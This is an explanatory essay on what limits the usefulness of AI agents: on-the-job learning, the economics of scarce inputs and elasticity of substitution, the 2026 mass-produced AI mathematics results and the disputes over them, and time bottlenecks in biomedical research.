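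These notes were also self-written, but they helped, while the ones in SkillsBench did harm. The obvious difference is that the banking agent wrote its notes after doing the work and getting feedback. That feedback is the closest counterpart to a mentor in any of these experiments. A model can't write down expertise it doesn't have, but it can record what it has learned from a result or an expert.

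This learning was limited, however, because the agent was given the same 97 requests again, so a correction came close to giving it the answer in advance. That would still help a bank whose customers keep asking for the same things, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent got better at requests it had never seen. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

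Tablan and colleagues showed that one model's notes can help another. Mistral gained 22 points from reading Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet gained about 7 from Mistral's. But Tablan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model did worse with another model's notes than with none.

Evidence on new assignments is less encouraging. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 sequences of five linked assignments that professionals based on their own work. In one, an agent reviews fixes to a chip design, then diagnoses a fault, adapts the fixes, gets security approval and writes to customers about the remaining errors. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of assignments and finished 23.3% of sequences. Telling agents which part of their work had failed and letting them revise it once added a median of 5.3 points.

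Those numbers don't measure learning very directly. An agent passes an assignment only if its work meets every item on a list averaging 27 items, and one failure ends the sequence. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish all five about 24% of the time. Agents also kept their notes in both versions of the test, so the 5.3 points reflect feedback and a second try, not memory. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes the missing comparison, which would wipe the agent's notes before each sequence. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that agents can't yet reliably improve from experience over long periods of use, and that seems fair.

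If agents could learn reliably on the job, a firm would no longer have to write everything down before an agent became useful. It would have to let the agent into its systems and have someone correct its mistakes, so access would depend more on permission and expert attention than on documents. One correction could reach every copy of the agent in the firm the same day. But firms would probably keep the lessons to themselves, and an agent's expertise might depend on where it had worked, much as a person's does.

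### Entering a field and working in it

The comparison with people holds best for private facts, where the same models went from failing most tasks to passing most of them once they had those facts. It holds fairly well for unwritten know-how and expert feedback, although a more capable agent can find some of what it needs without help. It mostly fails for published knowledge and fails completely for role models.

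Most of the studies of people measure who enters a field, which limits how much we can apply them to agents. Bell and colleagues counted who became an inventor, and much of the Olympiad contestants' loss came from never starting a doctorate. An agent already works in whatever field its user chooses, so the question is what it can accomplish there. The gap in invention between children from rich and poorer families therefore shows almost nothing about how far an agent would fall short without a company's files. The American biochemists of 1914 are a better comparison because they were already working when they lost access.

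## How far can one missing input hold back the rest?

The American biochemists who lost access to German research in 1914 still had their laboratories, their training and what they had already read. Their output suffered but didn't collapse, so these other inputs evidently made up for much of the loss. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity largely determines how much a very capable AI can add while another input stays scarce.

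### A formula for scarce inputs

Suppose AI takes over some of the tasks in an economy, and *s* is the share of all spending that goes to those tasks. AI multiplies productivity in them by *A*, while the other tasks go on exactly as before. If output was 1 before AI arrived, it is now

*Y* = (*sA*<sup>*r*</sup> + (1 − *s*))<sup>1/*r*</sup>, with *r* = (*e* − 1)/*e*

where *e* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Imagine that one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another. If *e* is 1, buyers use roughly 10% more of it relative to the other, and if *e* is 0.5, about 5% more. If *e* is 0, they use no more of it at all, because production follows a fixed recipe. A carmaker with free wheels still puts four on each car.

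The formula is easiest to follow when *e* is 0.5. Then *r* is −1, and output is 1 divided by (*s*/*A* + 1 − *s*). If AI takes over a third of the economy (*s* = 1/3) and doubles productivity there (*A* = 2), output is 1/(1/6 + 2/3), or 1.2. As *A* grows, *s*/*A* shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/(2/3), or 1.5. Even an infinitely productive AI could raise output by only 50%, because productivity in the other two thirds of the economy stays the same.

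Every *e* below 1 produces a ceiling of this kind. Since *r* is then negative, *A*<sup>*r*</sup> vanishes as *A* grows, and output approaches (1/(1 − *s*))<sup>*e*/(1 − *e*)</sup>. At exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as *e* gets close to 1 it turns into *Y* = *A*<sup>*s*</sup>, which has no ceiling. With *s* at one third, output becomes:

| Elasticity *e* | AI 10 times as productive | AI 100 times as productive | AI unlimited |
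|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.88 | 2.81 | 5.06 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 4.64 | no ceiling |

When the elasticity of substitution is low, nearly all of the gain in output comes from the first tenfold improvement in productivity. At an elasticity of 0.8, output can rise at most about fivefold, but making AI's third of the economy a hundred times as productive would still not triple it.

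### From 50% to 19%

The 50% case comes from Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) note in *AI in Science*. The reasoning also appears in an early draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by Jones and Tonetti (2026). About two thirds of GDP goes to labour. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI takes over all the work someone could do remotely with a computer, and that this work accounts for half of labour's share. That makes *s* one third, and they set *e* at 0.5.

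Jones's own essay appeared in a journal in the summer of 2026 with a gain of 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the journal's managing editor. The formula gives this new figure when *e* = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti had switched to by March. (The post describes the automated work as half of all inputs, but 19% is the answer for a third. Half would give 35%.) A modest change in one uncertain number therefore cut the estimated gain by more than half.

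Both figures also assume that the replaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double. By the same formula, with capital unchanged, output would double at *e* = 0.5 and rise by 48% at *e* = 0.3. This assumption is generous, since an accountant would need training to become an electrician. But the calculation implies that at least half of the possible gain depends on what work the replaced workers do next.

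Jones calls the scarce tasks "weak links". The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, whose "O-ring theory" is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, weak links also make AI more dangerous, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. With *e* = 0.5 in the formula, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%, but if software became a hundred times less productive, output would fall by two thirds.

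### Better AI or more tasks

If *e* is 0.5, an AI that is ten times as productive in a third of the economy raises output to 1.43 times its level without AI. Making the AI infinitely productive at the same tasks would raise output to 1.5 times that level, while extending it to half of the economy with no other improvement would raise output to 1.82 times. When inputs are hard to replace, bringing AI into new tasks raises output more than improving it at the old ones.

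A more capable model can take on new tasks, so capability affects *s* as well as *A*. Access also affects *s*. An agent may be able to do a task but lack the records, account or permission it needs, and providing them raises *s* without any change to the model.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that the United States would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving at their existing tasks but had never taken over new ones. Productivity here means output beyond what extra workers and equipment account for.

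### Growth that speeds up slowly

The ceilings above come from comparing two moments, so they don't show how long the change takes. Jones and Tonetti add time with a model in which firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. Machines improve faster than people, so firms give them more tasks. The extra output funds more research, which improves the machines further.

They fitted this model to US private business since 1950. To find out which tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic". In ChatGPT's estimates, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

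If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates very gradually. In the early draft, income per person is 4% above its old trend after 20 years (in 2040) and 19% above it after 40. (The match with the 19% for cognitive work is a coincidence.) With *e* at 0.3, the March version gives 3% and 13%, and Jones's slides from May give 4% and 15%. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, that population grows by 1% a year, that the economy invests a fifth of its output, and that new ideas become much harder to find as old ones accumulate.

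In Jones and Tonetti's model, it hardly matters for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% of tasks to people for good. How fast machines improve matters far more. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential task. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

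Both cases have the same low elasticity, so bottlenecks alone don't explain the small numbers for 2040. The slow case is slow largely because it assumes that AI will resemble the average machine of the past 70 years.

### When improvements multiply

Scientific research may follow different arithmetic. Agrawal and colleagues divide it into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, generating a specific design, and testing the design. In their model, the productivity of research is the product of the four stages' productivities:

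*ω* = *α* × *β* × *γ* × *δ*

Suppose AI makes three of these stages 100 times as productive and leaves the fourth unchanged. The product rises by a factor of 100 × 100 × 100, or one million.

Now suppose one team works through the four stages in order and spends a quarter of its time on each. The three faster stages shrink from 75% of the original time to 0.75%, while the fourth still takes 25%. The whole project takes 25.75% of the time it used to, so research goes about 3.9 times as fast. Even unlimited speed in those three stages would only make it 4 times as fast. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier formula with *e* = 0.5 and *s* = 3/4. If four separate teams worked at once, like stations on an assembly line, and the fourth was already at full capacity, speeding up the other three would not make research any faster.

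We can reconcile a millionfold gain with no gain by looking at what "productivity" measures at each stage. In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, a team is looking for the one molecule, among a huge number, that binds to a faulty protein. *γ* is the chance that any given test finds it, so the team needs 1/*γ* tests on average. *δ* is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time.

If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the laboratory limited to twenty tests a month would need 50 months on average to find a molecule that works. If AI raised the chance to 1 in 10, the search would take half a month on average. Running twice as many tests a month would halve either figure, so the two improvements multiply. But if AI only proposed more molecules of the same quality, the search would still take 50 months.

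Improvements therefore multiply only when one stage sends better material to the next, not just more of it. Gains from better material are also limited, because the first three stages in the model are represented by probabilities, which can't exceed 1. These are the probabilities that a question turns up in a given period, that a search through existing ideas yields a usable one, and that a test succeeds. To gain a factor of a million from those three stages, a team would have to start with a chance of 1% or less at each. Once every test succeeds, the team makes as many discoveries as it runs tests, and only faster testing can help.

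The sequential arithmetic fits work in which each stage takes a fixed amount of time regardless of how good the material is, as when a laboratory must grow cells before starting an animal study. Most drug projects contain both kinds of work. They reject most candidates early, when the gains from better choices multiply, and then test the rest in trials that take years.

Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to stay indispensable in parts of the process for about the next ten years. They don't predict anything close to a millionfold gain, and they describe even a doubling of long-run growth, from 2% to 4% a year, as transformational.

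### Are ideas the scarce input?

More discoveries will speed up growth only if a shortage of discoveries is holding it back, and economists disagree about whether it is. Since the late 1970s, US firms have tripled their inflation-adjusted spending on research, while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors concluded in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. They rely on an equation that Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives in its simplest form: productivity growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. If there are many more researchers and growth is no higher, each researcher must be contributing less. One of their examples is Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. Keeping it going takes 18 times as much research as in 1971.

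Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that this reasoning relies on inferring ideas from growth rather than observing them, so anything else that slows growth will look like a shortage of ideas. They linked patents to records of all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021 and measured separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

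Patents per research dollar rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research later got about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more. Patents that other firms cite and "breakthrough" patents showed similar trends, which makes it less likely that firms were just patenting more trivial inventions. Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar fell among companies listed on the stock market, so a study of only those companies would reach the opposite conclusion.

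The link between patents and growth in sales per worker also held steady. But the growth that firms shared regardless of their patents declined, and this drag was especially strong after 2002.

Part of the disagreement is about what "harder to find" means. Suppose ten researchers add 2 ideas to a stock of 100, and later another ten add 3 to a stock of 200. The second group finds more ideas per researcher, but the stock grows by 1.5% instead of 2%. Bloom and co-authors measure something like the growth rate, while patents per dollar are closer to a simple count. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the growth rate can fall while the count rises.

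Jones and Tonetti use an estimate from Bloom's study that doubling the stock of ideas cuts the number of new ideas from the same amount of research by three quarters. On that estimate, even the simple patent count should fall, but Fort and colleagues found it rising. The two conflict only if each patent represents a fixed quantity of ideas, and many important ideas are never patented.

Bloom's view is in one way more encouraging for AI. If researchers are the scarce input, millions of artificial ones would meet the economy's need, although it would keep needing more. In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, draws the opposite lesson from Fort's results. It argues that even a large increase in ideas from AI might not produce a boom, because other factors are holding back growth. It suggests three, none of which Fort and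 colleagues tested: slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, slower growth in the labour supply, and regulation and lobbying that protect large incumbents.

I think this overstates what their results imply. If the link from patents to growth is as strong as ever, a firm that gets more good ideas from AI should still grow faster than it would have without them. The drag would limit the benefit of extra ideas only if it consists of ideas failing to spread between firms. Fort and colleagues mention that possibility, in which case institutional uptake would be the bottleneck.

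### How large is the elasticity?

Most estimates of *e* come from studies of how readily firms replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies that puts the average at 0.3, and two recent papers that give ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits because, when machines become cheaper, firms not only use more of them for old tasks but also give them new ones. The estimates include both responses, while *e* should include only the first.

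Spending on computers provides separate evidence about *e*. In the earlier example with *e* at 0.5, a tenfold improvement in AI would cut the share of income going to its tasks from 33% to under 5%, because the price falls faster than use increases. If *e* were above 1, the share would rise. In the United States, the share of business income going to computers rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is good evidence that *e* was below 1 for earlier computers, but weaker evidence about agents, which can do many tasks that earlier computers couldn't.

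"Below 1" also includes a wide range of values. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate across just three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates exceed 1. Jones has therefore used both 0.3 and 0.5 in the same year.

A deeper objection is that *e* depends on how people have organised production. Agrawal and colleagues cite a comparison with electricity by the economists Mullainathan and Rambachan. Factories that only swapped steam engines for electric motors gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the whole factory around electricity. Someone who estimated *e* in the early years would probably have concluded that cheap power could do little to make up for a lack of other inputs.

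Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that companies have strong reasons to aim their inventions at whatever is holding them back, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas come from a single pool and nobody can direct them at the bottleneck. Coey also doubts that numbers fitted to the past 40 years or more will still hold once AI arrives.

Jones and Tonetti can reply with strong historical evidence. Businesses have reorganised around electricity, engines, computers and the internet, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year for 150 years. But Jones acknowledges that growth might have slowed without those inventions.

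Reorganisation may matter more by shrinking the part of the economy that AI can't reach than by raising *e*. Once *s* equals 1, the formula reduces to *Y* = *A*, which doesn't depend on the elasticity. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects much faster growth than Jones does, because automation would come earlier.

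All these estimates concern workers and machines. The elasticity between an agent's skill and its access could be quite different, and it probably varies a lot from case to case. Stronger models found many more of the facts buried in the fictional company's records than weaker ones did, so skill made up for a good deal of missing guidance. But if the company had deleted the records, even a much more skilled model could not have recovered those facts.

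## What can AI agents do when a problem fits inside a computer?

In pure mathematics and algorithm design, an agent doesn't need patient records, a laboratory or a regulator's approval. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that a computer can hold the problem, the attempted solutions and the check that decides whether they work. If poor access is what holds agents back in other fields, they should achieve far more here.

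### Solutions by the hundred

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and the manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the original problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* notes that five years earlier, AI systems struggled with simple word problems from primary school.

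Judging how reliably an agent solves problems requires knowing how many it attempted as well as how many it solved. Willison (2026) noted that when OpenAI published ten solutions in August, it didn't say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

The most striking October result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that they all lie on the centre line at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing region at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are none beyond 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, none below 1/8. Just over six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model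 Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), describes the work.

Agents also improved algorithms. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the October release, lists a way to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps, down from a previous best exponent of about 2.37. In November, OpenAI followed it with a proof that no method can achieve an exponent below 2.25, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

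Progress was just as fast on the less famous degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. With three links and two steps, the answer is ten points. For most combinations nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians maintain a table of the largest network found so far for each of 126 combinations. By 7 October 2026, contributors had replaced 192 records that year, across 80 of the combinations, an average of 2.4 replacements for each of those 80. The increase coincides with the arrival of capable AI tools, but the log for earlier years is incomplete, and DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the increase.

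### Why these problems suited agents

Mathematicians published lists of clearly stated, worthwhile problems decades before any agent existed. OpenAI had one of its earlier successes when it ran a general-purpose model on a collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The model settled a question about how many pairs among *n* points can lie exactly one unit apart. The professional mathematicians who contribute questions from their own research to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems also rate how notable a solution would be.

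Automatic checking makes it easy to tell whether a solution is correct. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes each step precisely enough for a computer to confirm that it follows from earlier ones. The October paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement of its result takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's library. Anyone who trusts Lean can accept the result after reading only those nine lines.

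Agents can also use the checker while they work. A wrong step fails at once, so the agent can try another without waiting for an expert. Other automatic tests serve the same purpose in algorithm design. DeBardeleben describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly changes a program and keeps the versions that score well. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. A computer can check a proposed network in the degree–diameter table just by counting links and steps.

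Without such a test, experts have to check the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems that specialists had set for the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

But the lists and Lean both existed before 2026. Earlier models could have used them, yet GPT-5 needed experts to correct its work on the Erdős problems. The main change was in the models and the computing power behind them. That fits the hypothesis that impact follows capability, but it doesn't count against the access hypothesis, because no other input was obviously scarce.

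### Did the agents run out of problems?

In October, the model made no reported progress on about 3,600 of the problems it received, so a longer list would not obviously have helped it more than greater skill or more time. Time may matter a great deal. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, took up to 10,000 agents and 88 hours, or up to 880,000 agent-hours. The average October result took three hours, although the two kinds of hour may not be equivalent.

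There are fewer *important* problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 apparent proofs of problems on a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, so one release may have solved 18% of that list. (AI models ranked the problems, so mathematicians might choose a different 500.) But solved problems also lead to new ones. Four other papers in the release already cite the zeta function result.

OpenAI chose which problems to give its model, and that choice affects how capable the model looks. The model solved or advanced 9% of the October problems, while OpenAI had announced a 45% success rate on an earlier list. The most likely explanation is that the earlier list was easier or better suited to the model.

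Some mathematicians object to the choice. One group, the Association for Human Mathematics, protested that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares this to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught mathematician Ramanujan who had requested his identities. The comparison is fair on the question of permission, since mathematicians publish open problems so that others will solve them. But we can't tell from a list of old questions whether these 4,000 were the most useful to attempt.

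### How much experts helped

OpenAI says a single agent produced almost every October result from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If so, most of the model's successes needed very little guidance. But OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

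The most famous results were exceptions. OpenAI concedes that its zeta function result didn't come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more computing. For the full Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). We can't tell from this how far Claude would have got alone. An expert who rules out a hopeless approach on the first day may save an agent months of work, though perhaps none if the agent can try every approach at once.

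### Whose method was it?

The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute about this kind of help. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, is whether a smooth fluid flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working with Alpöge on a related proof and hadn't published it. Buckmaster says in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the work. He had also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in his research. *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports his claim that this work influenced OpenAI's direction.

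*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any ties to other research. The company says it never saw the unpublished work and that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

Buckmaster's complaint covers two possibilities. OpenAI staff could have heard about a promising method and pointed the agents towards it, or the model could have learned from his prompts. OpenAI denies both, and the public accounts don't settle who is right. Buckmaster and Alpöge were certainly doing productive research, and in November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force, which Tao (2026) discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

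If Buckmaster is right, the agents benefited from a good idea of where to look, which no public problem list contains. Their success would then have depended partly on access to other people's unpublished research, much as American biochemists in 1914 depended on German journals. If OpenAI is right, the agents found the approach from public knowledge. Either way, they turned it into a computer-checked proof in 88 hours.

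Disputes like this could also reduce access. A mathematician who fears losing credit has a reason to keep ideas from colleagues and from any AI tool that a competitor runs.

### Where should scarce talent go?

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models how an organisation should divide questions between ordinary experts and a few geniuses, and what changes when AI supplies more geniuses. The paper places questions along a line, and everybody knows the answer to the one in the middle. The further a question lies from the middle, the less that answer reveals about it.

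Routine workers extrapolate from what is known. At distance *d* their answer is worth 1 − *d*/*q*, and beyond distance *q* they are so uncertain that they do better not to answer. Geniuses work out the exact answer at any distance, but the cost rises with the square of the distance, so their answer is worth 1 − *cd*<sup>2</sup>. AI geniuses do the same, with *c* at least as high as for human geniuses.

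Suppose *q* is 0.2, and *c* is 2 for people and 3 for AI. The values are then:

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius | Human genius's lead over routine | Human genius's lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

While geniuses are scarce, a manager should send them to questions at a distance of 0.2, exactly where routine workers give up. Closer in, routine workers do a decent job already. Further out, even a genius pays a high price for each answer. (If new knowledge is very costly, the best place for a genius moves inside the routine workers' range.)

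When AI is plentiful, a human genius adds more on the questions furthest from existing knowledge, at a distance of 0.5, than on those at 0.2, where an AI genius is nearly as good. At first, routine workers keep their old questions because organisations are slow to change. Eventually AI takes over those questions too, unless its costs are very high.

However, the last part of the human advantage depends on the assumption that AI's cost *c* is higher than the human one. If it fell below the human one, human geniuses would have no lead at any distance. The 2026 results make that a real possibility in mathematics. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered the October zeta function result "complete science fiction", which suggests that it was far from existing knowledge.

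Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also assume that the questions are given and that a manager knows how hard each one is. Mathematics comes close to this because it has published lists of open problems. In a field where nobody has stated the right question, the model leaves out the hardest part of the work, which is finding that question.

### Is posing the question harder?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made that objection to Amodei's "country of geniuses" in 2025. He expected current methods to produce "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. In *The Einstein AI model*, he recalls being an excellent student and then a mediocre researcher, because research required him to come up with his own questions. He argues that AI models are likewise good students, tested on hard questions with definite answers, whereas Copernicus had to doubt what every textbook said.

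Wolf expected a model to find an unusually elegant proof soon, but he didn't think that would count as a paradigm shift. The equivalent of Einstein's work in Go would be inventing the game, and in mathematics it might be connecting unrelated fields to open up a new area of research.

One part of Wolf's argument, that models hadn't created any knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, now looks outdated. In October 2026, the mathematician Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite tricks in the model's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative.

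Models can also depart from a standard approach. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is the question of whether any procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because a natural approach requires describing the whole numbers in terms of fractions in a particular way, and nobody could do it. OpenAI's model avoided that step. And 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples to general statements.

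Wolf's main claim holds up better, because people had posed the questions. A model that answers Hilbert's or Riemann's question hasn't shown that it could have asked it. There is some evidence that AI systems are weak at finding new questions. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system built a network of concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the system further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections among concepts. This is only one system, and a better one might move further from its starting point.

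It is less clear that asking questions is harder than answering them. Riemann stated his hypothesis in a short paper, and proving it took another 167 years. Wolf could reply that the achievement was seeing why the zeros mattered. But even if good questions are rarer than good answers, mathematicians already have enough of them to occupy agents for now. We would find out sooner whether Wolf is right in a field without such a stock of questions.

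### More proofs than readers

Wladawsky-Berger (2026), discussing later work by Agrawal and Gans, warns that genius-level AI may overwhelm demand in the short run. Mathematicians experienced this within days. By 8 October, OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Lean proofs covered 300 main results across the 719 remaining manuscripts, and the work of checking the rest fell largely on people outside OpenAI.

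Checking the 62-page solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions also means checking two other new results from the release that it relies on, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. Even with a Lean proof, people have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

AI can shorten this queue by translating more proofs into Lean. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived as 17 million lines of Lean, and the language's community certified it the next day after several independent checks. Someone reading one line a second without stopping would have needed more than six months to finish it. A version posted five days after the first had 76,000 lines, which would take about a day to read at that speed, though the reader probably wouldn't understand much of it.

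On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, they also criticise the companies for putting speed ahead of verification, credit and the passing on of knowledge.

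Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy for new understanding, because people could hardly solve one without understanding something new, which others could then learn from them. An agent can now produce a proof without any person learning anything. On the medallists' view, the 372 results are therefore more like a test score than a measure of impact.

Practical impact may also depend on understanding the results. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects uses to follow "if and when" mathematicians understand the new ideas, unless people leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. Four papers already build on the zeta function result, which suggests that agents may not have to wait for human readers. So the backlog limits what people learn more than how many theorems agents can prove.

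OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI results. These will need mathematicians to attend, but The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports fears that AI will undermine the value of graduate study. If fewer students train as mathematicians, fewer people will be able to understand the growing number of proofs that agents produce.

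## How much do data and experiments limit AI in science and medicine?

An AI agent can check a step in a proof in seconds, but to measure whether a compound shrinks tumours in mice, it has to wait for an experiment to run. Most of science and medicine depends on measurements like this, so an agent needs either existing data or a laboratory that can collect more.

### Nine tasks, one of them physical

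*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides a biomedical project into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, getting ethics approval, carrying out the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing a paper and getting it published. Carrying out the experiment is the only physical task.

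AI saves the most time on reading and analysis. PaperQA2, a system that searches and summarises scientific papers, wrote Wikipedia-style articles in about 8 minutes each, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Another agent took 5 minutes to find which genes were more active in one set of samples than in another, a job for which two bioinformatics centres quote 10 to 12 hours. AI also produces hypotheses and experimental designs quickly, but a quick hypothesis saves no time if it is bad.

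The project then has to wait for other people. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. After the experiment, a paper takes an average of 199 days to go from preprint to journal. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours per review in each round. If every reviewer worked a hundred times as fast but started no sooner, the author would wait almost as long. A journal that let AI review papers as they arrived could remove most of the 17 weeks. So the same AI capability could save hours or months, depending on whether journals change how they work.

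Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that the AI of 2025 could roughly double the speed of both mental and physical tasks. For much more advanced AI, they consider a scenario in which mental tasks go 100 times as fast and physical tasks 25 times as fast.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. They rest on 20 figures from 16 publications, and some of the speed-ups come from companies describing their own products. One is an anecdote about a PhD student who repeated years of earlier work in a week on a robotic platform. Several of the smaller speed-ups come from consulting, office writing and programming rather than biology.

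Some of the figures also measure how many experiments a laboratory completes rather than how soon it gets an answer. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in 8 days. A chemist taking half a day for each would have needed 344 days, about 40 times as long. But the system handled 16 samples at once, so a chemist who has to see each result before choosing the next experiment would gain much less.

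### Three months that stay three months

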